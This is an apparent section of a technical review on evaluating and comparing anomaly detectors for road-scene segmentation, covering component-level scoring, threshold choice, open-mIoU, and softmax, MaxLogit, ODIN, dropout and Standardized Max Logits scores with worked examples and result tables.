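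### Grading whole patches

Pixel scores give large objects more weight. A detector could reach 95% recall and still miss every small object if those objects made up less than 5% of the anomalous pixels. Chan and colleagues therefore also grade components, which are patches of touching pixels with the same label (diagonal neighbours count as touching).

For each true component $k$, they compute an adjusted intersection over union, or sIoU. Let $P_k$ be all the predicted patches that overlap $k$, taken together, and let $O_k$ be the pixels of all the other true components. Then

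$$\text{sIoU}(k)=\frac{|k\cap P_k|}{|(k\cup P_k)\setminus O_k|}$$

Without the subtraction of $O_k$, this would be the usual overlap measure, IoU. The subtraction matters when one predicted patch covers two neighbouring objects. In an example illustrated by Chan and colleagues, such a patch has an IoU of 0.50 with one of the objects but an sIoU of 0.99. They argue that, for a car, identifying anomalous regions matters more than counting the objects in them. Benchmarks that grade each object separately use instance-level AP instead.

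For each predicted patch $\hat k$, they compute the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the precision of that one patch. With $K(\hat k)$ for the true components that it overlaps,

$$\text{PPV}(\hat k)=\frac{|\hat k\cap K(\hat k)|}{|\hat k|}$$

A second threshold, $\tau$, turns these fractions into counts. A true component is found (TP) if its sIoU is above $\tau$ and missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted patch is a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is $\tau$ or less. The counts combine into

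$$F_1(\tau)=\frac{2\,\text{TP}(\tau)}{2\,\text{TP}(\tau)+\text{FN}(\tau)+\text{FP}(\tau)}$$

The final score is the average of $F_1(\tau)$ over the eleven values 0.25, 0.30 and so on up to 0.75.

Suppose a test set contains a large object of 10,000 pixels and a small one of 100. The detector marks 9,000 pixels of the large object plus 500 pixels of road next to it. The sIoU is 9,000/10,500, or 0.86, and the PPV is 9,000/9,500, or 0.95, so the object counts as found at every threshold. On the small object, the detector marks 40 pixels plus 20 pixels of road. The sIoU is 40/120, or 0.33, and the PPV is 40/60, or 0.67.

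| Threshold $\tau$ | Objects found | Objects missed | False alarms | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 (seven values) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 and 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.70. At the two strictest thresholds, the small object counts against the detector twice, as a missed object and as a false alarm, because the formula scores true and predicted patches separately.

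The same F1 formula applied to pixels gives 0.92 in this example. That score would still round to 0.92 whether the detector marked the small object perfectly or missed it entirely. The component score would be 1.00 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

Component scores are much lower than pixel scores. On RoadAnomaly21, the best method in the original test was maximized entropy, which trains the network to be unsure about outliers. It had an AP of 85.5% and an averaged component F1 of 34.5%. Methods can also rank differently on the two scores. SynBoost, which is related to image resynthesis but also uses the network's uncertainty, had a higher AP than image resynthesis (56.4% against 52.3%) but a lower component F1 (11.5% against 12.9%).

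### Discarding small patches

Component scores are sensitive to small false detections. If the detector in the example marked both objects well enough to count at every threshold but also flagged ten stray pixels in ten different places, its component F1 would fall from 1.00 to 0.29, while its pixel score would hardly change. Chan and colleagues therefore delete predicted patches under 500 pixels on the anomaly track and under 50 pixels on the obstacle track by default.

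The filter makes little difference for most methods on RoadAnomaly21, but a large difference where the objects are small. On RoadObstacle21, it raises the component F1 of maximized entropy from 30.3% to 54.2%. On Lost and Found, it reverses the order of the top three methods.

| Averaged component F1 on Lost and Found | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting | 56.9% | 25.2% |
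| Maximized entropy | 55.0% | 32.7% |
| SynBoost | 53.0% | 47.7% |

SynBoost produces few specks, so removing them helps it least. Either ranking is defensible, since a real system could include the same filter. But Chan and colleagues set the two limits from the smallest true components, which a developer would not know in advance. The limits are also larger than those components, which have 122 pixels on the anomaly track and 18 on the obstacle track, so the filter would delete even a perfect outline of either. The filter is optional, and teams may submit their own masks.

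### Who picks the threshold

Before any patches exist, someone has to choose the score $\delta$ above which a pixel counts as anomalous. By default, the SegmentMeIfYouCan software chooses the value that gives each method its best pixel F1:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}(\delta)\cdot\text{recall}(\delta)}{\text{precision}(\delta)+\text{recall}(\delta)}$$

This requires the test labels. A deployed car can't set its threshold this way because it has no labels for the objects it is about to meet. FPR95 has the same problem, since finding the threshold where recall reaches 95% also requires labels. AUROC and AP avoid the choice by covering all thresholds, but they don't measure how a detector would perform at the one threshold a car has to use.

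Chan and colleagues checked whether $\delta^*$ puts some methods at a disadvantage. For most of the six methods they tried, it gave a component F1 close to the best that any threshold could reach. The largest gaps were 2.8 points for maximized entropy on RoadAnomaly21 and 4.1 points for the MSP on RoadObstacle21. This makes $\delta^*$ a reasonable basis for comparing methods on the benchmark. But they chose every threshold on the test data, so the check doesn't measure how much a method's score would drop with a threshold chosen on other roads.

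A fairer test sets the threshold on one set of images and applies it unchanged to another. *DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) did this with the two test towns of StreetHazards, choosing the threshold on one town, grading on the other and then swapping them. Delić and colleagues choose the threshold on validation images when they split the score map into separate objects. Both procedures need labelled anomalies, and the public validation sets can be very small. The one for RoadAnomaly21 has ten images with 16 true components, and Chan and colleagues advise against tuning on it because it doesn't represent the test data.

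### One image at a time or all pixels together

Hendrycks and colleagues grade each StreetHazards image separately and average the results, whereas Chan and colleagues apply one threshold to all the pixels in a dataset.

The difference can be large. A test set might contain two copies of the example image, one in sunshine and one in rain, where rain raises the score of every pixel. In each image, the anomalous pixels score higher than all the normal ones, so both APs and their average are 100%. But if the normal pixels in the rain score higher than the anomalous pixels in the sunshine, the pooled AP is only about 50%, because no single threshold separates anomalous from normal pixels in both images. Averaging per image hides this failure because it in effect allows a new threshold for each image. Pooling better reflects how a car with a fixed threshold would perform.

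One advantage of averaging per image is that every image counts equally, which rewards a method for doing reasonably well across all images. A pooled score mainly rewards finding large objects.

Per-image AP is also undefined for an image without an anomaly, since there is no recall to measure. Every test image in StreetHazards contains an anomaly. On a real drive nearly all images would contain none, and every alarm in them would be false, so precision would be lower than on these benchmarks even if the detector worked equally well.

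### Grading known classes and anomalies together

Changing a network to improve anomaly detection can make it worse at recognizing cars and people. *Mask2Anomaly* (2023) describes an anomaly detector that fails to identify a person crossing the road. To measure this loss, Blum and colleagues report each method's mean intersection over union (mIoU) on the ordinary Cityscapes validation images alongside its anomaly detection results. In the Fishyscapes results that Grcić and colleagues compiled, the network behind the MSP baseline has an mIoU of 80.3%, but a network with an extra class for void has only 70.4%.

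This check covers only part of the cost, because nobody applies the anomaly threshold to the Cityscapes images. A network can keep its full mIoU even if its detector would flag half the road. Grcić and colleagues proposed open-mIoU to include these errors. They set the threshold at 95% recall and replace the class label of every flagged pixel with "anomaly", which gives $K+1$ labels for $K$ known classes. For each known class $k$ they compute

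$$\text{open-IoU}_k=\frac{\text{TP}_k}{\text{TP}_k+\text{FP}_k^{\text{ow}}+\text{FN}_k^{\text{ow}}}$$

The superscript stands for "open world". $\text{FP}_k^{\text{ow}}$ counts pixels wrongly labelled $k$, including anomalous pixels that the detector missed. $\text{FN}_k^{\text{ow}}$ counts pixels of class $k$ given any other label, including those wrongly flagged as anomalous. The average covers only the $K$ known classes. A perfect anomaly detector would therefore leave the network's ordinary mIoU unchanged, and any drop is due to the detector's errors.

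On StreetHazards, open-mIoU was much lower than closed-world mIoU for every method. A network using MaxLogit had a closed-world mIoU of 65.0% and an open-mIoU of 41.2%. DenseHybrid, which trains on outliers, had a lower closed-world mIoU (63.0%) but a higher open-mIoU (45.8%).

Because the threshold is set at 95% recall, open-mIoU depends heavily on FPR95. A network with an extra output trained to recognize outliers had an AP of 19.7%, compared with 7.5% for the MSP, but its FPR95 was 56.2%, twice the MSP's. Its open-mIoU was slightly lower, at 33.9% compared with 35.1%, although its ordinary mIoU was higher.

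Delić and colleagues report open-mIoU on ISSU, a road-scene benchmark with labels for both known classes and anomalies, at two thresholds: one that gives 95% recall and one that gives a 5% false-positive rate. On one part of the benchmark, the method UNO scored 9.8% at the first threshold and 55.2% at the second. At the first threshold, UNO wrongly flagged 89.7% of the normal pixels as anomalous, which left few to grade for known classes. Another method, PixOOD, scored much higher than UNO at the first threshold (32.9%) and slightly lower at the second (52.2%).

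The second threshold is closer to one that a car could tolerate, but missed anomalies barely affect the score it produces. When anomalous pixels are rare, mislabelling all of them as road or car hardly changes the average over the known classes, so a detector that flagged nothing would have an open-mIoU close to its ordinary mIoU. *DriveOSS* (2026), which extends the measure to 3D point clouds, therefore also reports the IoU of the anomaly class. It fixes the threshold on validation data before grading the test set.

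## Softmax confidence and the maximum logit as pixel scores

The simplest detectors leave the segmentation network as it is and turn its ordinary output into an anomaly score. They need no outliers to train on, and most need no further training at all. Four of them use only a pixel's logits $f_k$ or the softmax probabilities $p_k$ that follow from them:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}=-\max_k p_k,\quad s_{\text{entropy}}=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,\quad s_{\text{MaxLogit}}=-\max_k f_k,\quad s_{\text{energy}}=-\log\sum_k\exp f_k$$

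Blum and colleagues also tested the entropy because it depends on all the class probabilities, while the MSP depends only on the largest. Suppose that, with 19 classes, one pixel has 50% for "car" and 50% for "road", and another has 50% for "car" and the rest spread evenly over the other 18 classes. Both pixels have an MSP of 0.5, but the entropy is 0.69 for the first and 2.14 for the second. An even split between two classes is typical of a border, while a wide spread suggests something that resembles no class in particular.

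### A border pixel and an unknown object

Suppose a network has three classes: car, road and person. A pixel on the boundary between a car and the road matches both classes strongly and has logits (8, 8, 0). A pixel on a sofa matches "car" weakly and the other classes even less, with logits (3, 1, 0). Softmax turns these into probabilities of about (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) for the boundary pixel and (0.84, 0.11, 0.04) for the sofa pixel.

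| Anomaly score | Border, logits (8, 8, 0) | Sofa, logits (3, 1, 0) | More anomalous pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | −0.50 | −0.84 | Border |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.52 | Border |
| MaxLogit | −8 | −3 | Sofa |
| Energy | −8.69 | −3.17 | Sofa |

The MSP and the entropy rank the two pixels in the wrong order because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The sofa's top logit is 2 above the next, so softmax gives "car" fairly high confidence even though the sofa matches no class well. MaxLogit and the energy score depend on the overall level of the logits.

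Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that MaxLogit may do better at borders because of a "hand-off" between classes. From the car to the road, the logit for "car" falls while the logit for "road" rises. If "road" is already high by the time "car" drops, the largest logit stays about the same across the border, even though the probability of the top class dips to 50% in the middle. They offer this only as a possible explanation and did not measure logits along borders. The explanation would not hold if both logits drop in the middle. A border pixel with logits (2, 2, 0) would look more anomalous than the sofa under MaxLogit too, which may be why MaxLogit still marks some outlines of ordinary objects.

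Borders can greatly reduce a score's precision because they contain many pixels, and a real street has many borders. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, a single two-pixel-thick border running straight across has 2,560 pixels. If the image has about 1,100 anomalous pixels, as in the earlier grading example, and the whole border scores higher than all of them, precision can't exceed about 30% at any threshold.

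MaxLogit has its own weakness, because training does not directly control the overall level of the logits. Adding the same constant to all of a pixel's logits changes neither the softmax output nor the usual classification loss. Familiar objects tend to get high logits as a side effect of training, but how high can differ between classes such as "road" and "pole".

### How close MaxLogit is to the energy score

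The energy score sums over all classes where MaxLogit takes only the largest, but the two are closely related:

$$s_{\text{energy}}=s_{\text{MaxLogit}}+\log\max_k p_k$$

The last term is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class, and it reaches its minimum of $-\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For a network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes, the minimum is −2.94, so the two scores never differ by more than 2.94. At a border where two classes each get half the probability, the term lowers the anomaly score slightly, by 0.69. This is an advantage at borders, but the term also lowers the score of an unknown object that matches many classes equally.

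Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues included the energy score in their comparisons. Researchers have mainly used it in methods that also train on outliers, where the loss can directly raise the energy of outlier pixels.

### ODIN

ODIN keeps the MSP but changes its inputs in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature $t$ before the softmax, and it slightly alters the image beforehand. In the version that Chan and colleagues adapted to pixels, the altered image $\tilde x$ and the score are

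$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\log\max_k p_k(x;t)\right),\qquad s_{\text{ODIN}}=1-\max_k p_k(\tilde x;t)$$

The temperature makes the softmax less extreme. With $t=10$, the border pixel in the example has a top probability of 0.41 and the sofa 0.39, so the sofa is now the more anomalous of the two. At a very high temperature, the top probability is approximately

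$$\max_k p_k\approx\frac1K\left(1+\frac{\max_k f_k-\bar f}{t}\right)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average logit. Ranking pixels by this is the same as ranking them by how far the largest logit lies above the average, so a high temperature makes the MSP behave more like MaxLogit.

ODIN changes each colour value in the image by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability. It relies on this change having more effect on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. The method runs the network once, uses a backward pass to find the direction, and then runs the network again. In Chan and colleagues' timing test, ODIN took 16.7 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for the plain MSP on the same network.

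Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of their road tests because it relies on developers tuning its settings for each source of anomalies, and on a road nobody knows the source in advance.

### Comparing several predictions

Another approach is to obtain several predictions for the same pixel and measure how much they differ. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, makes this possible with a single network. If dropout stays on at test time, each run gives a slightly different prediction. An ensemble instead uses several networks with the same design but different starting weights.

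Chan and colleagues measured disagreement with the mutual information. If $p^{(m)}$ is the set of class probabilities in run $m$ out of $M$, and $H$ is the entropy, then

$$s_{\text{MI}}=H\left(\frac1M\sum_m p^{(m)}\right)-\frac1M\sum_m H\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty. The second is the uncertainty within each run. (Both Chan and colleagues and Blum and colleagues print the expanded formula with a sign that would add the second term, presumably by mistake.)

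The subtraction solves the border problem if the runs agree on the probabilities at the border. If every run gives a border pixel 50% "car" and 50% "road", both terms are 0.69 and the score is zero. If half the runs are certain that a sofa pixel is "car" and the other half are certain that it is "person", the average is again 50–50, but each run has an entropy of zero, so the score is 0.69. However, the predicted border may shift by a pixel or two from run to run, which also counts as disagreement. The score also misses any object that all the runs give the same wrong label.

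Dropout is slow because it runs the network repeatedly. In Chan and colleagues' test, it took 19.7 seconds per image, about ten times as long as another method that ran the same type of network once.

### Six detectors on StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly

Hendrycks and colleagues compared six detectors on their two datasets. Five of them used PSPNet, a segmentation network, trained for 20 epochs with a ResNet-101 backbone that extracts features from the image. These five were the MSP, MaxLogit, the probability of the "background" class, a dropout score and a "confidence branch". The dropout score was the variance of each class probability across runs, averaged over the classes.

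The confidence branch is an extra output $\hat c$ between 0 and 1 at each pixel. Training mixes the correct answer into the network's prediction, and mixes in more of it when $\hat c$ is lower. The loss also includes $-\log\hat c$, which penalizes low confidence, so the network should learn to lower $\hat c$ only where it would otherwise be wrong. At test time, low confidence marks an anomaly. The sixth detector, an autoencoder, was a separate network trained to reproduce the image, and its error at each pixel served as the score.

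| Detector | StreetHazards FPR95 | AUROC | AP | BDD-Anomaly FPR95 | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 33.7% | 87.7% | 6.6% | 24.5% | 87.7% | 3.7% |
| Confidence branch | 68.4% | 65.7% | 1.5% | 25.6% | 85.6% | 3.9% |
| Background class | 69.0% | 58.6% | 4.5% | 40.1% | 69.7% | 1.1% |
| Dropout | 79.4% | 69.9% | 7.5% | 16.6% | 90.8% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder | 91.7% | 66.1% | 2.2% | 74.1% | 64.0% | 0.7% |
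| MaxLogit | 26.5% | 89.3% | 10.6% | 14.0% | 92.6% | 5.4% |

MaxLogit has the best result in every column. Its comparison with the MSP is the most informative because both scores are computed from the same network output and neither requires any change to training. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous pixels in BDD-Anomaly, the MSP also flags about one normal pixel in four, and MaxLogit about one in seven. Skipping the softmax therefore gives a large improvement, but MaxLogit would still produce false alarms across the road.

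Dropout is second-best on BDD-Anomaly, but on StreetHazards it has the second-best AP and the second-worst FPR95. This is probably because its predictions vary greatly between runs for some unknown objects and hardly at all for others. The objects with high variation raise the AP, but the threshold has to be very low to detect enough of the others to reach 95% recall.

The autoencoder models the image itself instead of choosing among classes, so it doesn't produce the bright outlines that softmax scores have at class borders, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. But it reproduces ordinary street scenes so poorly that its errors are a weak guide to which objects are unknown. Later reconstruction methods add a second network to identify which differences between the original and reconstructed images indicate unknown objects.

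Hendrycks and colleagues write that all six methods do substantially better than chance. The AUROC figures support this, but some of the AP figures don't. A random score would have an AP of about 1.0%, based on the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues report for BDD-Anomaly, so the autoencoder and background-class methods are no better than chance by that measure. Label errors probably explain little of these low AP figures, since Hendrycks and colleagues checked images by hand and estimated that such errors affect 3.9% of the validation images.

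### Results on real road anomalies

Photographs of objects truly missing from the class list are a harder test for softmax scores than rendered scenes or held-out classes. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) lists results from the hidden test set of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the MSP has an AP of 1.8%, softmax entropy 2.9% and Bayesian DeepLab, a dropout network, 9.8%.

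Chan and colleagues tested four of the scores on their own two tracks and on two versions of Lost and Found. The bottom row of the table gives the AP of a random score, calculated from the share of anomalous pixels in each dataset.

| AP | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found (validation) | Lost and Found (test, road only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 28.0% | 15.7% | 5.6% | 30.1% |
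| ODIN | 33.1% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 51.0% |
| Dropout | 28.9% | 3.7% | 14.4% | 36.2% |
| Ensemble | 17.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Random score | 14.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Relative to chance, the MSP does much better on RoadObstacle21, where its 15.7% is about fifty times the random level, than on RoadAnomaly21, where its 28.0% is only about twice the random level. Its FPR95 is also lower on RoadObstacle21. To catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, it flags 16.6% of normal pixels there and 72.0% on RoadAnomaly21. One reason may be that the RoadObstacle21 evaluation covers only the road, so the borders between buildings, trees and sky don't count. Consistent with this, the MSP does much better on the version of Lost and Found where the evaluation covers only the road than on the other version, although the two contain different frames.

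The component scores are low on both tracks. At a threshold of $\tau=0.5$, the MSP finds 62 of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 and produces 1,503 false patches. On RoadAnomaly21 it finds 29 of 262 anomalies, with 714 false patches. These counts already exclude the smallest predicted patches.

ODIN beats the MSP on all four datasets, and both used the same network, so the gain comes from the temperature and the small change to the input image. The dropout results are harder to interpret because Chan and colleagues ran dropout on a different network, with a lower mIoU on Cityscapes (80.3% against 90.3%). Dropout's score falls sharply, from 14.4% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found to 3.7% on RoadObstacle21. RoadObstacle21 has more varied road surfaces, and the predictions may vary between runs as much on unfamiliar cobbles or wet leaves as on an obstacle.

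The ensemble performs close to random on RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Chan and colleagues do not explain this, and they describe the networks used for the other methods but not the ensemble's. The result is weak evidence against ensembles in general because a fault in this particular ensemble could be responsible.

Chan and colleagues did not test MaxLogit. The closest substitute is the older RoadAnomaly set of web photographs, on which Hendrycks and colleagues report that AP rises from 20.6% with the MSP to 24.4% with MaxLogit. FPR95 falls only slightly, from 68.4% to 64.9%. Switching to MaxLogit helps much less on these varied scenes than on BDD-Anomaly.

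The gain is larger on the validation set of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Jung and colleagues report an AP of 18.8% and an FPR95 of 38.1% for MaxLogit, compared with 6.0% and 45.6% for the MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues cite these results but list MaxLogit's AP as 38.1% and its FPR95 as 18.8%. They appear to have swapped the two numbers, which makes MaxLogit look about twice as good on both measures.

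### Standardized Max Logits, step by step

With plain MaxLogit, the typical size of the largest logit differs greatly from class to class, so a threshold that suits "road" may be wrong for "pole". Standardized Max Logits, a method by Jung and colleagues, corrects for this difference and then cleans up the score map in two further steps. It uses no outliers and doesn't retrain the network.

The first step compares each pixel with others that received the same label. The team runs the finished network over the training images once and records the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the largest logit among all pixels labelled $c$. For a new pixel with predicted class $\hat y$, the standardized value is

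$$S=\frac{\max_k f_k-\mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

and the anomaly score is $-S$. Suppose that pixels labelled "road" have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1, while those labelled "pole" have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. A "road" pixel with a largest logit of 9 gets $S=-3$, which is very unusual for road. A "pole" pixel with a largest logit of 8 gets $S=0.5$, which is ordinary for a pole. Plain MaxLogit would call the pole more anomalous, since 8 is less than 9.

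The second step, iterative boundary suppression, deals with the false alarms that remain at borders. Wherever the predicted label changes, the method marks a band eight pixels wide and replaces the values inside it with values from outside. Each pixel $z$ at the edge of the band takes the average of its neighbours outside the band:

$$S_z\leftarrow\frac{\sum_{u\in R(z)}m_u S_u}{\sum_{u\in R(z)}m_u}$$

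Here $R(z)$ is the 3 × 3 square around $z$, and $m_u$ is 0 for a pixel inside the band and 1 for one outside. After each pass, the band shrinks by one pixel on each side, so the pixels that have just received new values count as outside in the next pass. After four passes, every pixel in the original band has a value derived from the interiors on either side.

The third step, dilated smoothing, removes isolated specks away from the borders. It replaces each value with a weighted average over a 7 × 7 grid of pixels spaced six pixels apart, so the average covers an area 37 pixels across using only 49 values. This relies on neighbouring pixels usually belonging to the same thing.

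With all three steps, AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set rises to 36.6%, almost double that of plain MaxLogit, and FPR95 falls from 38.1% to 14.5%. The paper's supplement, *Supplementary for Standardized Max Logits* (2021), shows how much the settings matter:

| Setting | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| One border pass (band two pixels wide) | 36.3% | 15.5% |
| Four border passes (band eight pixels wide) | 36.6% | 14.5% |
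| Five border passes (band ten pixels wide) | 36.4% | 14.2% |
| Smoothing grid with no gaps | 33.3% | 14.5% |
| Smoothing grid with points six pixels apart | 36.6% | 14.5% |
| Smoothing grid with points ten pixels apart | 35.6% | 15.3% |

Jung and colleagues chose these settings on the same labelled images, which gives their method a small advantage in this comparison. The advantage can't explain the gain over MaxLogit, because even the worst setting in the table has an AP of 33.3%. Most of the benefit at borders seems to come from the first pixel on either side, since widening the band from two pixels to eight adds only 0.3 points of AP.

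Both clean-up steps could make very small objects harder to detect. If the network labels a distant box "car" and the patch is less than eight pixels across, the whole patch lies inside the border band. The second step would then replace its scores with those of the surrounding road, and smoothing over 37 pixels would dilute any that remained. This is a realistic case, since the smallest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 has 18 pixels.

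Standardizing also makes the method depend on its training images. On a snow-covered road, the largest logit might be well below the Cityscapes average for "road" at every pixel, so the whole road would look unusual. Chan and colleagues found that two other methods, which compare features instead of logits but also rely on Cityscapes statistics, typically performed worse when the scene changed.

### How much depends on the network

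The supplement also reports results for the three scores on the same validation images with two other networks. One is DeepLabV3+, as in the main experiments, but with a ResNeSt backbone instead of ResNet-101. The other is EfficientPS, which separates individual objects as well as classes.

| AP / FPR95 | MSP | MaxLogit | Standardized Max Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 | 6.0% / 45.6% | 18.8% / 38.1% | 36.6% / 14.5% |
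| DeepLabV3+ with ResNeSt | 7.9% / 57.7% | 22.6% / 51.1% | 31.4% / 30.4% |
| EfficientPS | 1.5% / 61.0% | 3.8% / 48.8% | 5.9% / 21.9% |

The order of the three scores is the same on all three networks. According to the supplement, Standardized Max Logits also beats the other two scores on three smaller backbones. But the choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. EfficientPS and the ResNeSt network have almost the same mIoU (79.3% and 79.1%), yet the AP of plain MaxLogit is 3.8% on EfficientPS and 22.6% on the ResNeSt network. Even with all three steps, EfficientPS has a lower AP than the ResNeSt network has with plain MSP. The design alone may not explain this gap, because Jung and colleagues used the published weights for EfficientPS, so the two networks also differ in training.

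A network can therefore segment known classes well and still have logits that are of little use for detecting unknown ones. All three networks date from 2021 or earlier, so their results don't reliably indicate how plain MaxLogit would perform with the backbones of 2025 and 2026. A newer type of backbone doesn't guarantee an improvement. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on whole images with thousands of classes, MaxLogit did slightly worse with a vision transformer than with a convolutional network.

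## What happens when tens of classes become thousands

MaxLogit beat the MSP on StreetHazards with only 12 classes, but Hendrycks and colleagues justify the score by a problem that arises when a classifier has hundreds or thousands of classes. Their experiments on that problem, and later tests of their claim, used one score per image. These experiments didn't involve borders or small objects in a familiar street, so the results apply only partly to road scenes.

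### How look-alike classes lower confidence

The ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as airplane and truck, are easy to tell apart. ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet, includes many breeds of dog. A network may clearly recognize a dog but fail to distinguish between several breeds. Softmax then divides the probability among those breeds, so the highest probability is low even though the network was trained on thousands of dog images.

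Suppose that a photograph of a dog gives ten breeds a logit of 12 and the other 990 classes a logit of 0. An unknown object weakly resembles one class, with a logit of 6, and the other 999 classes have a logit of 0. The top probabilities are

$$\frac{e^{12}}{10e^{12}+990}\approx 0.10\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+999}\approx 0.29$$

| Anomaly score | Dog | Unknown object | More anomalous image |
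|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | −0.10 | −0.29 | Dog |
| MaxLogit | −12 | −6 | Unknown object |
| Energy | −14.30 | −7.25 | Unknown object |

The MSP makes the same error at the border between a car and the road, where the probability is split between two classes rather than ten.

The error comes from classes that resemble each other. Long class lists tend to contain more of them, but length alone doesn't cause the error. If only one breed had a logit of 12 and the other 999 classes had 0, the dog would get a probability of 0.99 and the MSP would rank the two images correctly. The extra classes even help by lowering the unknown object's probability, which would be 0.98 in a ten-class network with the same logits.

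A longer list of classes gives an unknown object more chances to strongly resemble one of them, which would raise its largest logit, and MaxLogit does not correct for this. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the number of classes does not affect MaxLogit because logits are not normalized, but that is true only of the formula.

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, measured how the MSP degrades as the number of classes grows. They trained networks on random selections of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 700 images per class, and tested them on unknown plants, scenes and textures. Their FPR95 reverses the roles of the two kinds of image. It is the share of unknown images that pass as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. This miss rate rose from 17% with 50 classes to 77% with 1,000. Fifty classes drawn at random include few look-alikes, while the full list includes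 all of them, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of similar classes from the effect of a longer list.

### MaxLogit from ten classes to a thousand

On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference between the two scores, with an average AUROC of 90.08% for the MSP and 90.22% for MaxLogit. On Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. But the size of the gain depended heavily on the unknown images:

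| AUROC on Places365, by type of unknown image | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 96% |
| Noise with only two pixel values | 89% | 93% |
| Computer-generated blobs | 72% | 98% |
| Textures | 65% | 79% |
| Scenes outside the 365 classes | 61% | 64% |

The blobs alone account for about half of the average gain. On the scenes, which are the most realistic test for a scene classifier, MaxLogit improves AUROC by only three points and has a slightly worse FPR95 (89% against 88%).

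On ImageNet-1K, the paper's main results show an average AUROC of 84.6% for the MSP and 87.2% for MaxLogit. The MSP average appears to leave out the blobs, while the MaxLogit average includes them, even though MaxLogit did slightly worse than the MSP on them. Averaging all six test sets gives about 84% for the MSP and 87% for MaxLogit. The confidence branch, already weak on StreetHazards, fell to 31.1% on Places365, far below chance.

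*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 methods under common rules. It divides the unknown images into "near" sets, which are hard to tell from the known classes, and "far" sets, which are easier. Its ImageNet-200 benchmark uses 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes and the same unknown images as the ImageNet-1K benchmark.

| AUROC | Known classes | Near: MSP | Near: MaxLogit | Far: MSP | Far: MaxLogit |
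|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.0% | 87.5% | 90.7% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | 83.3% | 82.9% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 76.0% | 76.5% | 85.2% | 89.6% |

MaxLogit's advantage grows with the number of classes, but only on the far sets. On the near sets, the two scores stay within about half a point of each other, which fits the small gain on unknown scenes in Places365. The ImageNet-1K network is also larger than the other two, so the rows differ in more than the number of classes.

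MaxLogit's advantage over the MSP also depends on the network. *ViM*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, tested six networks that classify the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Averaged over four sets of unknown images, MaxLogit had the higher AUROC on three networks and the MSP on the other three. MaxLogit led by 94.6% to 89.4% on ViT, a vision transformer, but trailed by 76.8% to 79.5% on DeiT, another transformer, and by 75.4% to 78.0% on a modified ResNet-50. Recognizing 1,000 classes therefore does not guarantee that MaxLogit will be better. Ordinary classifier training does not fix the overall level of the logits, so some training recipes may produce logits that are much more useful for detection than others.

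### Species, and unknown objects that were already known

Some researchers reported that vision transformers made OOD detection almost trivial after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the full set of about 22,000 classes. They trained the transformers further on CIFAR-100 and treated CIFAR-10 as unknown, or the other way round. Hendrycks and colleagues object that more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10. The transformers had probably already learned to label many of the supposedly unknown objects.

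To avoid such overlap, they built a test set called Species, using wildlife photographs that people had posted on the website iNaturalist. It has more than 700,000 images of 1,316 species, none of them among the ImageNet-21K classes. A program discarded poor-quality images, and paid workers flagged others that were unclear or irrelevant. They then tested three networks trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K.

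| AUROC, MSP → MaxLogit | ResNet | Vision transformer | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microorganisms | 76.3% → 82.4% | 69.3% → 81.0% | 72.7% → 84.9% |
| Fish | 40.6% → 55.5% | 41.2% → 53.6% | 41.8% → 53.4% |
| Mammals | 45.0% → 50.0% | 47.6% → 47.5% | 48.1% → 46.3% |
| Average of ten groups | 54.6% → 63.2% | 53.7% → 61.9% | 54.7% → 62.5% |

The vision transformer has no advantage here, which supports the complaint about overlap. MaxLogit improves the average by about eight points on all three networks, but the starting level is hardly better than guessing, and 63% is still poor. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MaxLogit beats the MSP on every test set and for all three networks. In their own figures for mammals, however, the MSP scores higher on two of the networks, though by only 0.1 points on the vision transformer.

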